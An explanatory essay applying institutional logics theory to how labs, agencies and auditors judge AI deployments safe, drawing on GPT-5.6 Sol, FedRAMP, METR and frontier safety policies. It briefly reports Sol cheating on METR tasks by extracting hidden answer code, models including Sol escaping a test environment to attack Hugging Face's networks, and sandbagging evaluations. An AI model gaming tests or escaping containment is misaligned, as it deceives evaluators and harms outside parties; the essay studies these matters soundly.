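# How conflicting institutional logics shape what counts as safe in AI deployment projects

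## Institutional logics and the parties to an AI deployment project

An institutional logic is a shared pattern of assumptions, values and practices from which people learn which goals, evidence and authority are legitimate. Sociologists have used the idea since the 1980s to explain the behavior of hospitals, publishers, banks and government offices. It applies to artificial intelligence (AI) because several organizations usually share the work of deploying an advanced system. A company builds the model, an agency buys and runs it, and outside specialists test it. All of them have views on whether the system is safe, but they can mean quite different things by "safe".

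In late July 2026, for example, staff at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gained access to several of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, including the most capable, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026), which cites an unnamed source. HHS bought them through OneGov, a purchasing program that the General Services Administration (GSA) runs for federal agencies. OpenAI had released the models to the public on July 9 and to federal customers a day later.

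For OpenAI, "safe" meant that a set of listed dangers stayed under control. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), released with the models, OpenAI treated them as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but below its highest level, "Critical", in cybersecurity. It judged that its safeguards, such as training, filters and monitoring, would "sufficiently minimize the associated risks".

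The government bases its security authorization on different evidence. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews cloud services that agencies want to buy. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise had passed at the Moderate level, which covers controlled, unclassified information. The authorization applies to the cloud service, so the GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released later, reached federal offices in July under the existing approval. Evidence that a provider runs its service securely can be sound without showing what the model will help a user do.

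METR (2026), an outside research organization that evaluates advanced models, reached a narrower conclusion. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It did not declare the model fit for a health department, and it asked readers not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight". These three positions are compatible but overlap very little.

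### Where the idea comes from

The sociologists Robert Alford and Roger Friedland introduced the term "institutional logics" in 1985, as Thornton and Ocasio recount in *Institutional Logics* (2008). They saw capitalism, state bureaucracy and political democracy as contending orders within Western societies, each with its own practices and beliefs. In a 1991 essay they extended the list to the market, the bureaucratic state, democracy, the family and religion. Each order, they argued, has a central logic that shapes what people want and how they think it proper to pursue it. Institutional theorists in the 1970s and 1980s had mostly tried to explain why organizations in the same field become alike. Friedland and Alford focused instead on differences, and on what people do when the demands of two orders conflict.

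In 1999 Patricia Thornton and William Ocasio gave the definition of institutional logics that later writers repeat. They described these logics as "socially constructed, historical patterns" of material practices, beliefs, assumptions, values and rules through which people and organizations make their living, organize time and space, and give meaning to what they do. The definition came out of a study of American higher education publishing, where a market logic had replaced an editorial logic close to that of a profession. Publishers competed more for resources in the editorial years, but that competition had less effect on their decisions. Thornton, Ocasio and Lounsbury (2015), in *The Institutional Logics Perspective*, report that publishers made as many acquisitions in one era as in the other, but the meaning and consequences of those deals changed.

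Ocasio's explanation is based on attention. Institutions lead decision makers to rank issues by legitimacy, importance and relevance, and shape how they understand their own interests. People can therefore know a fact for years and act on it only once they see it as the kind of fact they ought to act on. If this holds for AI, a worrying test result will change a decision only when the people deciding consider that type of result relevant to their job.

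The most salient criticism of the theory arguably concerns its treatment of power, as its proponents Thornton, Ocasio and Lounsbury (2012) acknowledge in *Defining the Interinstitutional System*. They reply that culture determines which uses of power people will accept as legitimate, so power alone cannot explain why institutions change, but they concede that there is very little empirical work on this point. The criticism matters for AI because a lab may cite its safety policy out of conviction or because a customer expects it to, and one cannot tell which from the concept of a logic alone.

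### Ideal types

Researchers compare logics using ideal types, a tool developed by Max Weber. An ideal type is a deliberately pure description that researchers can compare with a messy real case. Thornton and Ocasio borrow an example from the sociologist Richard Swedberg, in which a woodcutter swinging his axe may be earning a wage, providing for his household or enjoying himself, and only the meaning of the act distinguishes these.

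Thornton revised the list of types in 2004, adding the professions and the corporation. She removed democracy, which she regarded as a feature that other orders can have; a corporation, for instance, can be run democratically. The 2012 book *The Institutional Logics Perspective* added community, which makes seven: state, market, corporation, profession, community, family and religion. In a review of the book, Friedland (2012) called its account a "creative reading" in which he sometimes did not recognize his own understanding of the logics. The typology is thus one school's working tool, and other divisions are possible.

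Several categories distinguish one type from another. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) applies the theory to the choices organizations make when they train and govern AI models, and explains five of the categories in plain words. The table combines these explanations with Thornton's entries for the four orders that matter most in a deployment project.

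| Category | State | Market | Corporation | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy (the grounds that justify a decision) | Democratic participation | Share price | Market position of the firm | Personal expertise |
| Authority (who may make binding decisions) | Bureaucracy | Activist shareholders | Top management | Professional association |
| Identity (whom the organization serves) | Social and economic class | Faceless | Bureaucratic roles | Quality of craft, personal reputation |
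| Norms (what behavior is acceptable) | Citizenship | Self-interest | Employment in the firm | Membership of the association |
| Attention (which information and risks come first) | Status of interest groups | Status in the market | Status in the hierarchy | Status in the profession |

Some of these entries fit AI awkwardly. Thornton and her co-authors meant them as illustrations for researchers to adapt to each setting. In a deployment project, an official who reasons from the state logic will want to know whether someone with a public mandate approved the system by the proper procedure. A manager in the corporate logic looks to the firm's position and to what top management decides. An evaluator trained in a profession cares whether competent peers would accept the method. In the market logic, a product is justified if customers buy it and investors approve.

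In July 2026, a combination of OpenAI models that included Sol escaped a testing environment and attacked the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident raised questions about how such models behave when no one has asked them to attack anything. The response from Pete Waterman, the director of FedRAMP, illustrates how an official's role can direct attention. He addressed the issue his office handles, telling a conference audience that companies with poor information security did not belong in the federal marketplace, Nextgov/FCW reported.

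### The parties and the stages of a project

A deployment project puts a particular AI system into use in a particular setting. Three kinds of party recur in these projects. A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, develops the most capable general-purpose models. A government deployer is a public agency, civil or military, that uses an AI system in its own work. A third-party auditor is an outside body that tests a model or checks a developer's claims about it. Auditors may be private, like METR, or public, like the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI lists evaluations of GPT-5.6 by that institute and by Apollo Research, a private organization that looked for "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

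The project begins with release, when the lab decides to let others have the model. Governments can be involved even at this stage. For weeks before July 9, only a small group of partners vetted by the US government could use GPT-5.6. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026) described the launch as the first of an American frontier model after clearance through a federal review.

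Procurement adds concerns about price, terms and eligibility. GSA has announced a 27-month OneGov agreement with OpenAI, expected to take effect on October 1, 2026, that gives agencies a 50 percent discount. Vendors need FedRAMP certification to take part in OneGov, so passing a security review is also a condition of selling to agencies through the program.

During configuration, a stage that is easy to overlook, an agency chooses which models its staff may use, with what data, and how far a model may act before a person confirms. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to follow both the company's own policy on high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that each application's developer can set. Two agencies can therefore buy the same model and end up with systems that behave differently. Any benefit or harm comes after configuration, when the system is used.

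OpenAI monitors its models during use by scanning for unsafe patterns across conversations. It has also committed to testing its own safeguards with automated attacks for as long as the models are in service. Agencies are responsible for some of the security too, and the FedRAMP materials set out which responsibilities belong to the provider and which to the customer.

Real projects do not pass through these stages in order. HHS received models newer than the security authorization covering them. OpenAI keeps adding features to its federal service through a process for notifying significant changes, and these additions can reopen configuration long after an agency has signed.

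### The parts of a safety judgment

Any judgment that a system is safe depends on which harms are considered, what threshold applies, what evidence is accepted and who is entitled to decide. Parties can disagree on any one of these while agreeing on the rest.

The lists for GPT-5.6 covered different kinds of risk. OpenAI's includes cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement, as well as everyday failures such as producing harassing content or accidentally overwriting a user's files. FedRAMP covers the security of the service and the data in it. METR concentrated on capabilities that might lead to a catastrophic loss of control. It put less weight on testing alignment (whether the model behaves as people intend) because it considers limited capability more important than alignment in preventing such a catastrophe with current models.

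Safety thresholds are choices, even when the measurements are precise. Before releasing Sol, OpenAI had it write the final answer in past ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often it would break the company's content rules. Forbidden sexual content appeared in 0.07 percent of turns, up 40 percent from the previous model's 0.05 percent. OpenAI called the increase notable, the absolute rate low, and the result within its "safety bar". Another organization could accept these figures and set a different threshold.

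The main measurement in METR's evaluation of Sol failed. It was meant to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when the evaluators counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when they counted it as success, and 71 hours (with an error range of 13 to 11,400) when they excluded those attempts. METR regarded none of these estimates as robust. It based its conclusion about self-improvement more on the long-run trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. That is a reasonable expert judgment, but it does not give readers an independent measurement.

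A second outside test points to a different disagreement over evidence. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol refused 66 percent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90 percent. OpenAI's case for release relies on barriers along the whole path to severe harm, so a low refusal rate need not overturn it, but it does make the case depend more on the other barriers.

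The right to decide was also split. OpenAI released the model after federal approval, and each agency still decides for itself whether to authorize the service before using it. METR had no right to decide at any stage. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, although METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions after the company's review.

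Three questions help identify a party's institutional logic: what does it treat as a risk, what does it count as success, and who does it think is responsible? Responsibility involves more than the right to decide, because the authority to approve a system and the ability to fix it may belong to different organizations, neither of which sees the whole deployment. For example, an agency can authorize a system it cannot retrain, while the lab that can retrain it does not run the agency's programs.

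### The dispute over "AI safety"

Researchers disagree about what "AI safety" means. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broadest reading, on which a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Bias, misinformation and breaches of privacy then count as safety problems just as engineered pandemics do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would probably agree with this definition, although the field often works with a narrower one. Some researchers reserve the term for catastrophes from future systems, while others treat the field as a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want policymakers and funders to weigh each harm on its merits, and they point out that how the field is defined also affects whom governments consult as experts.

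Policy texts divide along similar lines. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. The Blueprint is about keeping risk acceptable under normal operation, and it counts discrimination among the harms. SB 1047 was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could satisfy either and fail the other. For example, a system that health officials use to summarize benefits applications would fail the Blueprint's standard if it served some groups of applicants worse than others, even though it posed nothing close to the dangers that OpenAI grades as High or Critical.

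Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", a concept loose enough for different communities to cooperate around without agreeing on what it means. People who fear extinction may see little point in asking "safety for whom?", since everyone would be a victim, but for an agency that decides who receives a service, it is one of the first questions to ask. This looseness makes joint projects possible, but it also means that partners can discover late that they meant different things by "safety".

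### Mixed logics

No organization is a pure example of one logic, so assigning a single logic to each party would give misleading results. Thornton and colleagues stress that any actor may belong to several institutional orders at once, and the health care studies they review support this. In the United States, the medical profession once dominated health care, but professional, state and managerial-market logics came to coexist in the field, with none dominant. In the Canadian province of Alberta, physicians and the government settled into a contentious balance of power. Organizations whose core work follows more than one logic over a long period are known as hybrid organizations and have their own research literature. Identifying the logic behind a given decision requires evidence, such as interviews or a close study of an organization's documents.

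The parties to the HHS deployment mixed logics in this way. METR reported its uncertainty and the limits on its independence, as careful professionals would, but it worked on terms that gave the company it was evaluating a right of review. In announcing its FedRAMP authorization, OpenAI argued that public servants should not have to wait for secure access to advanced AI, described the security evidence behind the approval, and then directed agencies to an authorized reseller and a sales form.

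## How researchers identify the logic behind a safety decision

Officials who approve or reject an AI system usually give reasons, but they seldom name the institutional logic behind them, so researchers have to infer it. In 2016 Trish Reay and Candace Jones, who study organizations, described three methods for inferring it. Sarkar and Faik apply these methods to decisions about AI.

### Matching, counting and interviewing

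Pattern matching starts from the ideal types of the state, the market, the profession and the other orders. The researcher first guesses which orders are likely to bear on a decision and works out who would have authority under each in that setting, what would make a choice legitimate, and which risks would get attention. The researcher then assigns each feature of the real process to the type it most resembles. Sarkar and Faik give the example of the human judgments that companies collect to train a model. A company that combines the preferences of a community's members treats the community as a legitimate source of values, whereas one that buys judgments from a contractor is closer to the market. A single organization can match different types on different features.

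A researcher who matches decisions to a list of ideal types can find only the types on that list. Ocasio, Mauskapf and Steele (2016) argue in *History, Society, and Institutions* that societal logics are products of history, which people build up through collective memory of events, rather than timeless ideal types. If they are right, Thornton's 2004 table may fit an AI company poorly, and a researcher who relies on it may force a match.

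The counting method, which Reay and Jones call pattern deduction, works on large bodies of text. In Sarkar and Faik's version, the researcher decides in advance which phrases stand for which logic and counts them in policy statements, strategy papers and press releases. They suggest "return on investment" for the corporate logic, "fairness metrics" for the professional logic and "value for money" for the market logic. Such lists are easy to get wrong. A government auditor, for example, may well use "value for money" to defend taxpayers, which fits the state logic better than the market logic.

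Jones (2013) describes in her presentation *Content Analysis* how she derives the word lists from the texts themselves. She chooses a field and its influential journals, and usually analyzes the texts by paragraph because a paragraph contains a complete thought. She groups different forms of the same word, counts how often each word occurs, and keeps the most frequent nouns and verbs. After adjusting for text length, she tests statistically whether the words tend to occur together, and reads them in context to check the computer's coding. Words that repeatedly occur together form the vocabulary of a logic.

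Jones and Dunn used this approach to study medical education between 1967 and 2005. The words for a "care" logic included "clinical", "clerkships", "family" and "community", while those for a "science" logic included "basic", "research", "laboratory" and "hospital". Both lists were reasonably consistent. Care scored 0.72 and science 0.94 on Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure where a score near 1 means that the items vary together closely. Someone working from intuition would probably have put "hospital" under care. Jones rejects universal dictionaries because even similar professionals use words differently.

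Even careful word counts can reflect the type of document rather than the logic behind it. When Jones and another colleague compared texts about architecture, the most frequent words in state officials' requests for proposals included "submit" and "qualification", which almost any request for proposals would contain. AI safety documents have standard vocabularies too, so a difference in wording between a company's system card and an agency's security file may reveal little about how either organization reasons.

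Researchers may also find a logic because they expected to find it. Weber, Patel and Heinze (2013), in *From Cultural Repertoires to Institutional Logics*, try to avoid this with a seven-step method that measures how far the categories in a set of texts form a logic, which they illustrate with the history of alternative livestock farming. Large language models have made this kind of text analysis available to many more researchers, but Linköping University's (2026) summary of a recent article on the subject warns of problems with reproducibility, bias and sensitivity to the wording of prompts.

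In pattern induction, the third method, researchers interview people, watch them work, group similar remarks and actions, and gradually build broader categories, rather than starting from a list. It is slow, but it can reveal how people use a logic in practice. *How institutional logics matter* (2016) argues that many studies portray logics from too far away and treat them as if they were things, and it calls for more ethnography of this kind. In an ethnography of a rape crisis center, Zilber found that people worked hard to negotiate which logic was relevant to an event and what it required of them. They did this by telling stories about the event together, and their positions, emotions and perceived interests influenced the result. Counting words in the center's written policies would probably not have revealed any of this negotiation.

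### From a logic to its consequences

Sarkar and Faik build these methods into a five-part procedure. The analyst first identifies the logics behind an organization's decisions about an AI system, such as who labels the training data, which safety tests to run and what its contracts require. The analyst then asks how those logics relate, especially whether a secondary logic guides any decisions or only supplies the language used to describe them.

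The third component is the field in which people will use the system. The analyst lists the logics of that field, notes any that the AI project shares, and looks for arrangements that limit the shared ones. Universities, for example, already compete for students, so an AI system shaped by a market logic could strengthen that logic there unless something, such as faculty control over the curriculum, limited it. For the fourth component, the analyst examines whether outside pressure, perhaps from regulators or affected communities, changes how the organization makes its own decisions.

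The last component links logics to harms. Sarkar and Faik assign risks to each logic, such as surveillance for the state, market failure for the market and gatekeeping by experts for the profession, and connect these risks to a published catalogue of harms. The analyst then studies contracts, staffing and accountability arrangements to judge which harms are likely in a given case. This makes the procedure useful in practice, but a mistake in the first component affects the final result. For example, an analyst who mislabeled a health agency's decision as market-driven would start from a list of harms that omitted privacy violations.

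### Hybrid or hijacked?

The distinction between hybrid and hijacked logics is probably the most useful part of the procedure for judging an organization's claims about safety. In a hybrid, more than one logic shapes the organization's criteria, practices and accountability. A logic is hijacked when the organization uses its language but makes decisions according to another logic. For example, a company would have hijacked an ethical logic if it talked about ethics to enter a new market but didn't change how it worked.

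Drawing on McPherson and Sauder's study of a drug court, Sarkar and Faik first set aside decisions to which the secondary logic could not have applied. Sometimes rules exclude it. For example, an agency cannot consult the public about test results whose disclosure would endanger national security, so the lack of a consultation is not evidence of insincerity. In other cases the logic does not suit the decision. It would make no sense, for instance, to ask a community to choose the numerical settings of a training run.

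They apply three tests to the decisions that remain:

- **Durability:** whether the secondary logic persists over a long period or appears only on particular occasions.
- **Integration:** whether it shapes core work, such as evaluation, accountability and governance, or only a few isolated decisions.
- **Conflict resolution:** whether the organization has a coherent way of settling clashes between the logics, for example by separating roles and responsibilities.

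They put some weight on the last of these. A company that cannot explain how it settles conflicts between ethics and profit gives outsiders little reason to believe that ethics guides it.

Sarkar and Faik illustrate the whole procedure with a hypothetical case. A public research university buys an AI tutoring system for its large undergraduate courses under a long-term contract. The vendor has trained the system partly on the university's records of past student support, and it controls the training data, the safety principles and the benchmarks. The university can change little beyond access and the system's general instructions. It has evaluated the system using the vendor's safety reports and some basic tests of teaching quality. A committee of administrators, technology staff and faculty oversees the system, but students report problems directly to the vendor. Official statements describe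 the tutor as a complement to human tutors, while internal planning documents include expected savings on graduate student labor. The graduate student association objects to the loss of work and to the use of its members' past tutoring as training data.

Sarkar and Faik identify two main logics, profession and market, by matching the case to ideal types, though they call this method pattern deduction. Tutoring follows professional principles of teaching, but the university justifies the purchase by its need to stay competitive. They suggest that market thinking could spread from tutoring to other activities, such as research. They expect the faculty on the committee to protect teaching quality to some extent, but they find nothing in the arrangement that protects graduate students' jobs or their rights over the data.

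They then classify the case as a hybrid, but their argument for this is weak. Their evidence for durability is the length of the contract, which shows that the commercial relationship will last but not that professional standards will. For integration, they cite the market-driven reason for the deployment. That is evidence that the market logic has influence, but they need to show that the professional logic does too. Their evidence on conflict resolution is better, because the vendor handles technical issues and the committee keeps the final say within the limits of the contract. But the case doesn't indicate what the committee would do if a cheaper arrangement taught students less well.

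The contrast between the official statements and the planning documents comes close to Sarkar and Faik's own definition of a hijacked logic. But faculty sit on the committee, and the university tested teaching quality. Minutes showing that the committee had once given up a saving to protect teaching would remove most of the doubt, but the case includes none, so "undetermined" would have been a safer verdict. The distinction also depends heavily on access to internal documents. Those documents raise the suspicion of hijacking here, but an outsider studying a real deployment might see only the official statements.

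### Two logics at an airline

*In Artificial Intelligence (AI) We (Dis)Trust?* follows AI projects in three departments of a European airline, which it calls BlueSky. The researchers did 21 interviews, averaging 46 minutes each, and one of them observed work at the airline's headquarters for 48 hours over a week. They also read annual reports, sustainability reports and industry papers. One member of the team had previously worked for the company. They coded the material inductively, then used the literature on institutional logics to refine and label the patterns they had found.

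The researchers identified two logics. Under the one they call instrumental–analytic, people value calculation, consistency and repeatable performance. They interpret it as a mixture of the corporate and market logics. Under the contextual–normative logic, people judge whether a result suits the situation and is ethically defensible. The researchers see it as a mixture of the profession and community logics.

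In the first department, analysts built a model to predict which customers would respond to a credit card offer. Several had doctorates, and most preferred to avoid the commercial side of the airline to protect their scientific integrity. They divided the customers into 11 groups based on a statistical test. The marketing team could not make sense of the groups, and one analyst admitted that in some cases the analysts couldn't either. The analysts reran the model with advice from marketing and began asking their colleagues in advance how many groups they could use.

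The pricing department started out more cautious. It bought an AI system that recommended ticket prices, but its analysts doubted that the system could replace years of experience with a route. On one route, where BlueSky competed with a low-cost airline, the system kept recommending higher prices. To the analysts' surprise, the flights still filled. Trials on similar routes gave the same result, and the department automated pricing on those routes with as little human intervention as possible.

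Then a train accident left people in one region with no transport except air travel. Demand rose and the system raised fares, as its designers intended, but the analysts stopped it. A team leader told the researchers that the airline had a social responsibility and did not want to exploit people who had no other way to travel.

The third department, a data science lab, built a tool to predict how much room each flight would have for cargo. It combined information that cargo officers had previously collected by hand from several departments, and the cargo manager credited it with almost a million in extra revenue. On one flight, however, the tool predicted room for 450 kilograms. The manager sent only 350 to be cautious, and even that did not fit. Some causes of the tool's errors were hard to capture in data, such as how skillfully the ground crew stacked the cargo. The lab responded by comparing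 predictions with outcomes, adding buffers and bringing in feedback from other departments.

The researchers explain these decisions through trust and distrust, which they treat as separate attitudes that people can hold at the same time. Staff trusted a system when it met the standards of the instrumental–analytic logic, and distrusted it when it violated those of the contextual–normative logic. Departments with high trust and little active distrust automated, while those with strong trust and strong distrust chose "augmentation", in which people and the AI system share the work. The pricing analysts at first had limited trust and little distrust, which led to restricted trials, but the researchers left this combination out of their main model because it occurred in only one department.

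The researchers also describe two practices that helped staff reconcile the logics. In "mindful evaluation", people treat an AI system's output as a proposal to question. Senior pricing analysts, for example, taught junior colleagues to challenge a recommendation before approving it. In "proactive safeguarding", the organization builds limits into its use of the system, through checkpoints or regular contests between human and machine.

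Evidence from the three departments supports the theory to different degrees. A cargo forecast that is wrong by more than 100 kilograms would worry a manager under any logic, and the marketing team complained that it could not use what it had received. The decision on fares is stronger evidence because the analysts overruled a system that was working as intended. But one of them also mentioned the time and money the airline would need to win back angry passengers, so even here the motives were mixed.

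### Rival readings of a single logic

At BlueSky, the friction came from a clash between two logics. Waldorff and van Gestel (2025), in *A Controversial Digitalization Strategy for the Police's Crime Prevention in Denmark*, found that people can also disagree about what a single logic requires. They studied the Danish National Police between 2013 and 2022, as it tried to shift from responding to crime to preventing it with data. The case concerns data analysis in general, but any agency adopting AI could face the same issue.

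Their main evidence was a set of 23 documents, about 600 pages, and three earlier studies of the Danish police. Waldorff also spoke to six people, including the national police commissioner, but only for background. The two researchers coded the documents from the bottom up and then matched the results to the ideal types. They found three logics, each of which gave people grounds both to support the strategy and to resist it.

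| Logic | Reading that favored the strategy | Reading that counted against it |
|---|---|---|
| State | Analysis helps the police prevent crime and explain their work to the public | It draws attention away from emergencies, where citizens expect a quick response |
| Corporation | Analysis directs resources to the areas of greatest need | Police data are unreliable, and improving them takes up resources |
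| Profession | Analysts bring expert knowledge and methods of prevention | Good police work depends on experience and fast action |

These disagreements had practical effects. Police data came from systems designed for administration, and some officers thought careful record-keeping was a waste of time. Much of what officers knew from the street was never written down, so analysts could not use it. The analysts, many of them from universities, felt they had to defend their place in the organization. In 2020 the prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, criticized "pseudo-work" at the center of the police, and a political agreement moved many positions to local districts. The national analysis published in 2017 was the last of its kind.

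Waldorff and van Gestel call this "intra-institutional complexity". They have fairly good evidence that it existed, but they acknowledge that they did not examine the tensions between logics in depth, so they cannot show that disputes within a logic caused more trouble than disputes between logics. Some of the rival readings may not be readings of a logic at all. For example, a manager who cared only about efficiency could object to the police data because the data were bad.

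Still, the finding complicates attempts to predict safety judgments. Two officials could both reason from the state logic and reach opposite conclusions about an AI system that forecasts disease outbreaks, if one prioritized prevention and the other worried about taking staff away from urgent cases. Labeling both officials "state" would not explain either conclusion. The researcher would have to establish how each official interpreted the state logic before seeing what they decided.

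### The charge of circularity

Alvesson, Hallett and Spicer (2019) see a deeper problem with how researchers infer logics. In *Uninhibited Institutionalisms*, they point out that the usual definition of an institutional logic already contains beliefs, practices and their effects on people and organizations. A logic can hardly cause behavior that is part of its definition, because, they write, it "cannot explain what it already is". They admit that this interpretation may be extreme and that some institutional research avoids the problem.

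The tutoring case is open to this objection. Sarkar and Faik infer a market logic from the university's reason for buying the system, which was its wish to be competitive. Saying that the university bought the system because of a market logic only restates that reason. The airline study has a milder version of the problem, because the interviews that revealed the two logics were largely about the decisions that the logics are then used to explain. The study anticipates this objection and argues that the logics come from the wider society and that BlueSky's staff only adapted them. That argument would be more convincing with evidence from outside the airline, or from before the AI projects began.

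In *Speaking for Human Being*, Friedland, one of the theory's founders, and Arjaliès (2024) concede a lot to the critics. They quote the sentence about a logic not explaining what it already is, and reply "Just so." On their account, beliefs and practices depend on each other, so the circularity is in the world and not in the definition. The first task is to find out whether a logic exists. A logic here means a recurring set of practices that depends on belief in some good that nobody can observe directly. They say that researchers are still mostly at this stage, three decades after the theory began.

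Friedland and Arjaliès also deny that the theory covers everything, since much of social life is not institutional. Ocasio and Gai made a similar argument in their 2020 reply to the critics, *Institutions: Everywhere But Not Everything*. In 2021 Lounsbury and colleagues pointed out a related gap in understanding how the parts of a logic fit together. Waldorff and van Gestel say researchers still do not understand this in detail.

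These replies defend the use of logics as description, since it can be informative to learn that an agency's rules, training and habits form a coherent pattern, even if the pattern has no separate cause. They give less support to the claim that an agency rejected an AI system *because of* its logic. That claim needs evidence of the logic from a source other than the rejection, such as documents or training materials that predate the decision. Friedland and Arjaliès suggest checking whether practices stay regular regardless of who carries them out. If a safety office kept the same criteria under a new head with a different background, the criteria would seem to belong to the institution rather than the person.

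### Interest, power and dependence

A researcher who avoids circular reasoning still has to consider a simpler explanation, that people call a system safe or unsafe according to what benefits them. A safety verdict can also result from power, when a senior official imposes it on colleagues who disagree, or from resource dependence, when an organization does what the people who control its money expect.

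Schneiberg and Clemens, in *The Typical Tools for the Job* (2006), a review of research methods in this field, warn that these explanations are difficult to tell apart. Many studies have shown that organizations respond to their surroundings, but this doesn't prove culture is responsible. For example, some researchers predicted that companies with federal contracts would come to resemble public agencies. A company might do so because it had absorbed the government's values, or because it was afraid of losing the contract. Similarly, an AI vendor that obtains the security certification needed to sell through OneGov may or may not share the government's view of what makes a system safe.

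Evidence of self-interest doesn't refute the theory, however. Thornton and Ocasio hold that logics shape rational, deliberate behavior, so a calculating manager may still rely on a logic to know what counts as a gain. Zilber's observations fit this view, because perceived interests at the crisis center affected how people applied a logic but didn't replace it. But a theory that can accommodate both principled and selfish behavior needs to make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

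The publishing study described earlier is one of the better models, because Thornton and Ocasio estimated the effects of competition separately for the editorial and market periods. As Schneiberg and Clemens recount, competition had little or no effect on the replacement of chief executives in the editorial period and a strong effect in the market period. In related work, Thornton found the same pattern for mergers and for the adoption of a structure with separate divisions. If executives had only been responding to economic pressure, that pressure should have had similar effects in both periods. Other things also changed over those decades, so the result does not rule out every alternative explanation, but it is much stronger evidence than a quotation from a mission statement.

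A similar comparison could help explain the airline's decision on fares. If the analysts were mainly protecting the company's reputation, they would probably intervene when the public is likely to notice, as after a train accident. If they were following an ethical standard, they would probably also intervene when a price rise exploits a few stranded passengers and nobody else is likely to find out. The researchers describe only the public case, so both explanations remain possible.

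Explanations based on interests can be circular too. An analyst who infers an auditor's interests from its verdict, and then uses them to explain the verdict, makes the same mistake that Alvesson and his colleagues criticize. A fair test would have to specify both the logic and the interests beforehand.

Researchers could give the same AI safety evaluation report to people with different professional training who faced the same consequences for their budgets, careers and legal liability. If logics matter, the participants should ask for different evidence and perhaps reach different verdicts; if self-interest explains everything, they should largely agree. The researchers could then change the stakes, for example by telling some participants that rejecting the system would lose their agency a large discount. If the verdicts changed with the stakes but the stated reasons stayed the same, that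 would point to self-interest and be good evidence of a hijacked logic.

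## How frontier labs decide that a model is safe to release

Frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish the rules they intend to follow when they release a model. These frontier safety policies link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require, and outsiders can use them to compare what a lab promised with what it later did. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 is a useful case because Astra was the first model the company rated "Critical", the highest level in its policy.

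### The release rule

A lab can release a model once it has concluded, for each danger on its list, that either the model's capability is below a threshold or the safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three areas of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

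Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar structure. Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a "critical capability level". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Anthropic has moved further from a simple rule. In its first policy, in 2023, it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, has separate sections for industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and risk reports, plus an appendix of commitments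 that relate to competitors.

The arguments in the risk reports use degrees of likelihood. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has not detected. If they did, it thinks a catastrophe is only "somewhat likely" to be averted. A reader who disagrees with one of these estimates can see which conclusions depend on it, which is harder when a lab gives only a verdict of "sufficient".

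### Choosing the dangers

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for a model's capability to cause the harm, and a way to measure that capability. The harm must be severe, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must also be harm that people could not already cause with older tools, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

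In the first version of its framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion, the risk that models could change people's beliefs on a dangerous scale. It dropped the category in April 2025, saying that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

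The reasoning is consistent, but OpenAI introduced the five criteria in the same revision that removed persuasion, so it chose the test and the result together. A propaganda campaign that swung an election might do enormous damage that can't be counted in deaths or dollars. Google DeepMind made the opposite choice five months later, when it added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. The two labs have similar research staff and commercial pressures, and the corporate and professional logics are present in both, so neither logic explains the difference.

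The requirement that a danger be measurable comes from research, where untestable claims count for little. In a safety policy, it has the side effect of excluding harms that are hard to measure from the release rule.

### How OpenAI tested Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before. It confirmed the rating on September 1, after more tests. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

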